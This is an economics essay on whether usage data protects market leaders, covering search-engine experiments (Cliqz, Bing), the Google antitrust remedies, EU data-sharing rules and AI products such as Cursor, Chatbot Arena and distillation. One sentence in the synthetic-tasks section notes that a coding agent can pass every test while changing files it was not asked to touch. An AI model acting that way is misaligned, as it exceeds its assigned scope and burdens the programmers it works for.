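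*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) explains that close competitors have the most relevant data for each other because they serve the same customers. But even if an exchange improves every firm's predictions, a firm that improves less than its rivals can lose market share. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) describes a contract that, in its model, avoids this by leaving every firm better off. In tests on real data, the gains were largest when the prediction task was hard or the firms already had similar datasets. A dominant firm and a newcomer have very different amounts of data, so they may gain less from such a contract than two established rivals would.

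## Search engines as a test of the value of usage data

In the economic models, a leader's advantage depends on how much additional customer data would improve the product. Researchers have measured this best for web search. A search engine keeps an index of web pages and a log of the results people clicked after each query. If most people who search for "tax office opening hours" skip the first two results and click the third, the engine can move that page to the top for the next person.

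Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide. If it leads because of a better algorithm, a rival could catch up by writing a better one. But if it leads because of its click data, a rival with an equally good algorithm would still give worse results and attract too few users to collect the data it lacks. Comparing Google with smaller engines can't show which explanation is right, because they differ in both algorithm and data.

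### Removing click data from Cliqz

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small privacy-focused search engine in Munich, to separate the two explanations (*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, 2025). In April 2020, Cliqz ran 5,000 queries from German users at 12 levels of click data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had, while keeping its algorithm and index fixed.

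To simulate having less data, Cliqz multiplied each click count by the chosen percentage and rounded down. If ten people had clicked a page after a query, the count became five at 50%, one at 10% and zero at 1%. The algorithm also used clicks from similar queries, so a search for "Lady Gaga best hits" could use clicks from "Lady Gaga best songs".

Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers collected them for only 493 of the queries and five of the data levels. About 560 online workers and two research assistants rated the top five results on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which engine had produced them. They also rated Google's and Bing's results for the same queries.

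| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per week in the sample | Share of all searches | Effect of more data on Cliqz's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving at 100% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving at 100% |

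For popular queries, a fifth of Cliqz's data was nearly enough to reach its best quality. For the two rarest groups, which accounted for 74% of searches, ratings were much lower and were still rising when Cliqz used all its data. With 1% of its data, Cliqz found no results for 250 of the 493 queries, according to the paper's supplementary materials. With all its data, it found none for 16, while Google and Bing always returned results.

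For popular queries, raters scored Cliqz's results about as highly as Google's. For rare queries, Google's ratings fell slightly and Cliqz's fell a lot. A better algorithm or index at Google could explain some of the gap, but the experiment shows that a lack of data explains at least part of it.

The rounding may exaggerate the effect on rare queries. A page with a single recorded click always loses it at the 50% level, whereas deleting a random half of the log would keep about half of such clicks. On the other hand, Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, and Klein and colleagues expect that retraining would have made the results worse. They leave open whether Cliqz could have matched Google with more data. Cliqz announced its closure two days after the experiment.

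Klein and colleagues conclude that the search market can become more competitive only if large engines share data, but that sharing alone probably wouldn't be enough. The experiment shows only that more data would have helped Cliqz, which doesn't establish that sharing is necessary. Google's original algorithm relied on links between web pages, and the company began using click logs only in 2001. Klein and colleagues argue that this step turned search into a market where a company's ability to compete depends on its data, and that it made Google the market leader by 2003.

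### Diminishing returns at larger engines

Most other studies measure quality by the click-through rate, usually the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) analysed several hundred billion searches on two large engines. The click-through rate rose with the number of earlier searches for the same query, but more and more slowly. An increase from 300 to 1,900 earlier searches added about two percentage points.

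Schaefer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in Learning from Data*, found a gain of three to five points on Yahoo between a query's first search and its 5,000th. Yahoo also learned faster when it had information about individual users. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Chiou and Tucker studied changes in how long search engines kept their logs, and found little sign that shorter storage made results less accurate. This is compatible with the other findings if most of the benefit of usage data comes from recent clicks.

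Observational studies like these can confuse the effect of data with the ease of a query. For example, people search for "facebook.com" very often, and it has one obvious answer. To avoid this, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026) followed 43,991 new Bing queries through their first year and compared each query only with itself.

Another difficulty is that the people who search for a news event on the first day may click more than those who look it up later. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in click-through rate that came from a change in the top result. This works if extra data affects clicks only through the results that Bing shows. For a query with n earlier searches, they fitted the curve

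click-through rate = α + β · (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here α is the starting rate, β sets the size of the gains and θ sets how quickly they shrink. With the estimated values, β = 0.0056 and θ = 0.95, the curve is close to a logarithm, so each doubling of the data raises the rate by roughly the same amount. A hundred more searches raise the rate by about 2.9 percentage points for a query with one earlier search, 0.5 for one with 100 and 0.01 for one with 10,000.

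The curve predicts that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate across all searches from 23.5% to 24.8%. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. New queries rarely become very popular, so the prediction for common queries extends the curve well beyond most of the data it is based on.

An experiment in China gives some support for an effect of this size. As Klein and colleagues report, Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a smaller search engine that received data from the market leader. When they cut off that data for randomly chosen users, the click-through rate on search suggestions fell by 4.6%. Bing's predicted gain is 5.5% of its current rate (1.3/23.5), though for search results rather than suggestions.

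### Why people stay with Google

Better results help a rival search engine only if people try it. In spring 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 Americans who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches on a desktop or laptop computer. The final analysis covers the 1,461 participants who met all the conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them mainly used Google at the start.

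The researchers asked one randomly chosen group of Google users which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it. Bing's share of their searches rose only from 0.7% to 1.9%, so the effort of changing a setting doesn't explain why most people use Google.

The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users in that group switched. When the payment ended and the researchers asked them to choose again, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. In an exit survey, 66% of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected. The 33% applies only to people who were willing to switch for $10, and participants in paid surveys may care more about small payments than the public does.

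A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back afterward. Two months later, those who had accepted still made 46% of their searches on Bing. In the exit survey, 38% of those who still used Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

The experiment also tested how much people care about the quality of results. For half of the people given the two-week, $10 offer, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page. Clicks on the top result fell from 23.7% of searches to 8.4%. The lower quality therefore affected clicks despite position bias, the tendency to click whatever comes first. These users also rated Bing's quality lower than the others did.

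Yet Bing's later market share was only 3.4 percentage points lower among people with the reversed results. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could range from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about two. The reversal also kept the same results on the page, so a patient user could still find the right one. A small engine that lacks data on a rare query may omit the right result altogether, which could drive more people away.

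The reversal changed clicks on the top result by 15.3 points, about twelve times the 1.3-point change expected from Google's data. If market share responds in proportion, the data would add about 0.3 points to Bing's share among people who have tried it. Even if the reversal changed that share by nine points, the gain from the data would be less than one point.

### Simulated remedies

Allcott and colleagues combined these estimates in a model of desktop search in the United States, with Google and Bing as the only choices. In the table, "no barriers" means everyone pays attention, has accurate information about both engines and can switch without effort. The last column gives the change in the value people get from search, in dollars per user per year.

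| Scenario | Google's share | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose an engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users must choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| No barriers | 75.7% | +$5.92 |
| No barriers, and Google shares its data | 75.6% | +$5.94 |

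Sharing Google's data with Bing would barely change the market, because Bing would improve only slightly and most Google users would never notice. The effect stays small even when the researchers assume that users respond to quality as strongly as the experiment allows. Policies that lead people to try Bing shift the market far more. However, making Bing the permanent default would harm many people who strongly prefer Google, because they would never get round to switching back.

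The model doesn't include firms' investment decisions. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's theory, described in the previous section, data makes later innovation cheaper, so sharing could matter more over several years than it does in this model. Microsoft supplied the Bing logs. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation. The main finding on data sharing goes against Microsoft's interest in getting Google's data.

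### A very small engine and a large one

The Cliqz and Bing results are compatible. Bing has about 11% of searches in the model, so combining its data with Google's would give it roughly nine times as much data. An engine with a thousandth of the market's searches would get a thousand times as much. On a logarithmic curve, if nine times the data adds 1.3 points to the click-through rate, a thousand times the data adds about 4. The same shared data could therefore help a newcomer much more than it helps Bing, although this calculation assumes that a tiny engine would learn in the same way as Bing.

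Rare queries also make up a larger share of searches on small engines. In the Cliqz sample, 74% of searches were for queries that appeared about once a week. On Bing, about 39% were for queries that appeared fewer than 100 times in a year, or less than twice a week. Google's users could have typed a query thousands of times that Cliqz's users typed once.

Moreover, a search engine's results can improve without its market share growing. With more data, Cliqz might have become much better and still had few users. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, but search engines' market shares had barely changed by September 2024. Klein and colleagues mention this as a test of how much a better algorithm can achieve without more data. The nearly unchanged shares fit equally well with Allcott and colleagues' explanation that Google users don't find out when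 Bing improves.

Klein and colleagues also point out that their raters ranked Google first, Bing second and Cliqz third, the same order as the engines' market shares in Germany. With only three engines, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The match also doesn't establish that usage data improved the results, since better results could have attracted more users.

### The American case against Google

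In August 2024, a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collected in 13 months. The court treated this scale as a barrier to competition. Google paid about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which kept rivals from gaining the users who would have supplied the data.

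The court also described internal Google experiments suggesting that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. Allcott and colleagues cite this as support for their finding that people respond weakly to quality. The experiments also suggest that a market leader facing little threat from rivals has less reason to keep improving, a possible harm that the simulation leaves out.

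In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data, but not its advertising data. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, but he barred it from making those deals exclusive. Google has since argued in a court filing that the government's proposed measures for carrying out the order go beyond its intended scope, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

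Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the verdict overturned and argues that competing with a better product never breaks antitrust law. The two sides jointly asked the court to give the case priority and hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

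Critics consider the remedies too mild. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that they leave Google with the means it used to break the law. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. Allcott and colleagues' results support the government's emphasis on defaults over data, since default settings affected market share far more than data did. But the results also suggest that a ban on payments could leave many users worse off if Bing bought the default positions instead.

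### European data-sharing rules

The European Union has gone further on data. Its Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest technology platforms, gives rival search engines a right to Google's data on how it ranked results, what people searched for, which results they saw and which they clicked. In July 2026, the European Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must provide this data. The decision takes effect in January 2027, according to Davison's *Europe requires Google to share data* (2026).

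AI chatbots can also receive the data if they include a search function and meet the other conditions (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). A chatbot that searches the web before answering has to choose which pages to read, and Google's records of which pages people clicked could help it choose. On the same day, the Commission ordered Google to open its Android phone software to rival AI assistants (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). The Android order could do more for competition than the data-sharing order if the main obstacle is that people never try a rival.

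Rivals will get new records daily for five years, at prices based on Google's costs. The records will also include the searcher's approximate region. Rijo (2026) reports these details in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, along with the Commission's rejection of Google's proposal to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data.

The Cliqz experiment suggests that dispute mattered because a rival can already learn the best results for popular queries from its own users, so a dataset without rare queries would leave out the most useful part. But rare queries are the hardest to make anonymous. Thousands of people type "weather Berlin", while a search that combines a surname, a village and an illness may identify the person who typed it.

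Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, raised related concerns in a May letter to the Commission. The proposed rules would anonymise only the person who made the search, so privacy law would still apply to anyone else whose details appear in the data. Google and each recipient would be separately responsible for complying with it. The Board also warned that the same safeguards might not be enough in other cases, and asked the Commission to monitor how well they worked.

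Once data sharing begins, researchers could repeat the most important part of the Cliqz study with more data instead of less. They could ask people to rate a small engine's results for the same rare queries before and after it gains access to the data, and use Google's results over the same period to allow for other changes. To learn whether better results attract users, they would also need to follow the engine's market share for much longer.

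## Usage data in competition between AI products

To test directly whether usage data protects a chatbot, coding tool or companion app from competition, a researcher would train the same model with and without a company's data, release both versions, and count the customers each one won. The Cliqz experiment made the training comparison for a search engine, but did not include the release or the customer count. Among companion apps, Chai found that each tenfold increase in data added about 11 points to its gain in conversation length, and Meta found that recent conversations were more useful than old ones. Neither company's test included a competitor, so both provide less direct evidence on whether such data also keeps rivals away.

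### What the owner of a product can record

When a programmer uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's model inside another company's editor, the model's developer receives the request and sends back an edit. The editor can then record whether the programmer kept the edit, rewrote it or deleted it an hour later. The model's developer can infer some of this from later requests, but the editor's owner has a fuller record. A company that owns both the editor and a model can train on that record, as Cursor did with Tab and Composer.

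A code editor that offers several companies' models also gives its owner a rough comparison between them. If programmers keep 70% of one model's edits and 60% of another's, the second model may be weaker. The comparison is only rough because programmers may give the harder jobs to the model they trust more.

The argument that usage data gives a product a competitive advantage is strongest for coding tools, because their owners can see much of the result within the product. A chatbot's owner can see that someone asked how to handle a dispute with a landlord, but usually not how the dispute ended. A companion app's owner sees almost everything, since the conversation is the product, but can measure only how much people use it, not whether it is good for them.

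### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

In June 2026 SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, said it would buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*. The blogger onyxdigital, in *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, cites a SpaceX filing showing that in April SpaceX had taken an option to buy Cursor and agreed to supply it with computing power and to work with it on improving models, including Grok.

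Grok 4.5 came out in July, before the sale closed. Cursor says the model's training included trillions of tokens of data on how people interact with code and software tools. SpaceXAI states in the documentation for the next version, Grok 4.6, that it had supplemental training on anonymised records of work in Cursor.

Most of the trillions of tokens may be code rather than feedback. If each of Tab's 400 million daily requests carried 2,500 tokens of the surrounding file, Cursor would handle a trillion tokens a day. Those tokens would come with at most 400 million decisions to accept or ignore a suggestion, and much of the code would be repeated from the same files. As onyxdigital points out, the companies haven't disclosed whether the data was public code, private code, prompts, or accepted and rejected suggestions. A model can learn from all of these, but only accepted and rejected suggestions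 are feedback on its output.

Grok's results also don't show how much the data helped. Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of nine benchmarks, but Cursor also credits a longer training run, curated text written by other models, and an improved training method.

It is similarly hard to tell from the price how much the data was worth to SpaceX. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) lists what SpaceX stood to gain: a growing sales channel, business customers, engineers, records of how people use the product, and proprietary coding data for its "lagging" Grok models. It puts the price at $60 billion, or 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion, compared with $50 billion, or 25 times, in Cursor's own fundraising. Even if the extra $10 billion reflected only Cursor's particular value to SpaceX, it would have to cover everything on that list, not just the data. When the deal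 closed in August, Cursor (2026) emphasised access to SpaceX's computing power. That is weak evidence that the data mattered less, since a company has good reasons not to tell its customers that a buyer wanted their data.

The purchase also put Cursor's access to some models at risk. OpenAI said in August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models from 12 November. According to IDC (2026), the concern is that Cursor handles a large, concentrated stream of OpenAI's answers to programming tasks, which its new owner could use to train Grok. Nobody had accused Cursor of doing so. OpenAI later extended access without giving an end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and the renamed product still offers models from Anthropic, Google and others.

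I think this limits the advantage described above. The more useful an editor's records are for training a competing model, the more reason its model suppliers have to withdraw. If the best models are withdrawn, programmers who like to choose among models may leave, and the editor would lose their future data.

### Ratings on a public comparison site

Developers whose models appear on Chatbot Arena, the comparison site now called Arena, can get some of its visitors' prompts and votes, so the site is a small test of what such data is worth. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days the site showed OpenAI's or Google's models in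 up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen AI.

The team trained a 7B model three times, each time on about 166,000 examples, and varied only the share that came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
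|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 50,000 or so Arena examples added 19 points and the next 67,000 added seven, so a developer with a modest share of the data could get most of the benefit. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the prompts and how much from the answers and votes.

Arena correctly objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model's win rate on the live site would more than double. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's, but a correlation across existing models could weaken once developers train for the test.

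The two sides also give different figures for who gets the data, mostly because they count different groups of models. Arena puts the share of open models at 40.9% and accuses the researchers of putting it at 8.8%. The paper's figure is 8.9%, and it covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is reasonable for visitors, but it also creates a small version of the feedback loop.

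The other dispute was about private testing. Meta tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4, and choosing the best of many scores favours versions that scored well by luck. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first responses did not address this problem. In its longer reply, Arena estimates that the boost is about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even match into a 51.6% win rate. It says the boost disappears as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena sells testing to developers.

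Singh and colleagues call the gain on ArenaHard overfitting because MMLU scores didn't rise with it. That is a fair complaint about a leaderboard, but if a company's paying customers send similar prompts, the same training would fit the product to their needs. The company would have to train on new data regularly to keep this advantage. On Chatbot Arena, about 7% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month, but the mix of users kept changing, and the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% in 20 months.

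### How far behind the followers are

If usage data gave a large lead, firms with fewer users should fall far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from when a public proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index to when the open-weight model became available.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
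|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 days behind on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The true lag may be longer, because the leading companies could have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

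These gaps reflect every difference between the firms, including data, computing power, staff and money. Usage data could give a lead of more than three months only if the followers had some other strength that partly offset it. Meta and Amazon both have vast consumer businesses and their models still trailed, so having many customers elsewhere evidently isn't enough.

The gap also varies by skill in a way that usage data doesn't explain very well. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. That lag is longer than in ordinary conversation, even though users' reactions should matter less in cybersecurity because a program can often check whether an attack worked. Some developers may limit their models' cybersecurity skills on purpose, which would weaken the comparison.

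This does not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, a follower that is always three months behind never has the best model available, and customers may pay a good deal for that model. Second, benchmark indexes mostly measure ability at difficult tasks. They would hardly show that a chatbot had learned when to be brief or that a companion had become enjoyable to talk to, and these are the qualities models are most likely to learn from users' reactions.

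### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower can also get some of the benefit of a leader's usage data without having it. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. If the leader has used millions of user reactions to make its answers clearer, the answers the follower copies will be clearer too.

Training a model on a competitor's outputs can take surprisingly few examples. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a 72B model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use one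 expensive query repeatedly.

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and a developer who uses it needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

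This affects how to read the lag in the previous table. If followers are close partly because they copy the leader's answers, they also benefit from the usage data that improved those answers. The data may then be quite valuable to the leader and still not protect it for long.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict training competing models on their models' output. These terms are probably easier to enforce against a large, visible customer like Cursor than against someone with many small accounts. They also don't cover open-weight models from other firms. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western labs now use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic data, so Western and Chinese labs copy from each other's models.

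Distillation works best for chatbots and coding tools, where most of the value is in the answer itself. It doesn't transfer the information a product has stored about each user, which gives that user a separate reason to stay. It also helps less with decisions such as when an editor should show no suggestion, because the right threshold depends on how that editor's users feel about interruptions.

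### Tasks that need no users

Coding tools have the best records of outcomes, but synthetic tasks can also replace those records better in coding than in other fields. An AI developer can delete a feature from a program, ask a model to rebuild it, and run tests to check the result, without a programmer watching. Cursor relied heavily on such tasks to train Composer 2.5, although it has many users.

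Grok 4.6's developers similarly had Grok 4.5 rewrite the worked examples for the next stage of training, covering science, software engineering and office work, and used other models to filter out the bad ones. The company owns a very large stock of usage data, and it wouldn't have generated so much of its training material if that data were sufficient. The two could well be complements, since real sessions show which tasks people bring and synthetic ones supply as many solved examples as the company can afford.

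A coding agent can pass every test and still write more code than the programmer wanted or change files it wasn't asked to touch. A competitor without users would have to guess what programmers prefer in these respects or pay annotators to judge the agent's work.

Companion apps have nothing like a test suite to check their output. Meta's team did well with paid annotators, so even these apps can do without users' ratings, but the annotators worked on conversations from real users. Simulated users seem a poor replacement for now, because the simulators that helped in Suh and colleagues' study had learned from real messages. A new companion app could start from public chat logs such as WildChat, but few people in those logs talk to the same character every evening for a year.

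### Permission to use the data

A company can't train on everything its product records. The first limit is the default privacy setting, which most people never change. Suppose 5% of an app's million users change it. If training is on by default, the company can learn from 950,000 people, compared with 50,000 if users have to opt in. On Chai's curve, that difference would amount to about 14 points of conversation length, though people who volunteer their data are probably not typical.

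Many programmers object to having their data used for training, and Cursor has a privacy mode that prevents this. In the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, a user quotes an undated company statement that more than half of all Cursor users have the mode switched on. The editor marks each request with the user's choice, and if the mark is missing, Cursor's servers treat the request as private.

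Losing half the volume would matter little by itself, only about three points on the same curve. The larger problem is that the remaining data may contain too many small projects and too few of the large, old codebases on which businesses most want help, because programmers at banks or hospitals have more reason than students to keep their code private. Cursor says its customers include 64% of the Fortune 500, according to onyxdigital, who found no statement of whether Grok 4.5 was trained on paying businesses' data.

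Companies can also offer a discount in exchange for permission to train on users' data. The same forum user quotes another coding tool's policy, under which model providers don't keep data or train on it, except that the developer of Grok Code Fast 1 could use the data to improve the model while it was free. A firm that can afford such discounts can therefore collect data faster than it could from its ordinary customers alone, which helps a rich entrant as much as an incumbent.

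SpaceXAI's data supply is broader in one respect, because it draws on several products. The company lists posts on X, data from users and contractors, and anonymised Cursor records among the sources for its models. Anonymising such records is difficult because a code file can identify its owner through a server address, a comment or the name of an unreleased product.

Privacy law also limits the use of records about identifiable people. European law requires a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for processing personal data. A conversation about someone's marriage is more clearly personal data than a log of edits and keystrokes, and onyxdigital describes the status of such logs as unsettled under South African law. Companion apps hold the data that rivals would find hardest to replace, but using that data in training is also the hardest to justify.
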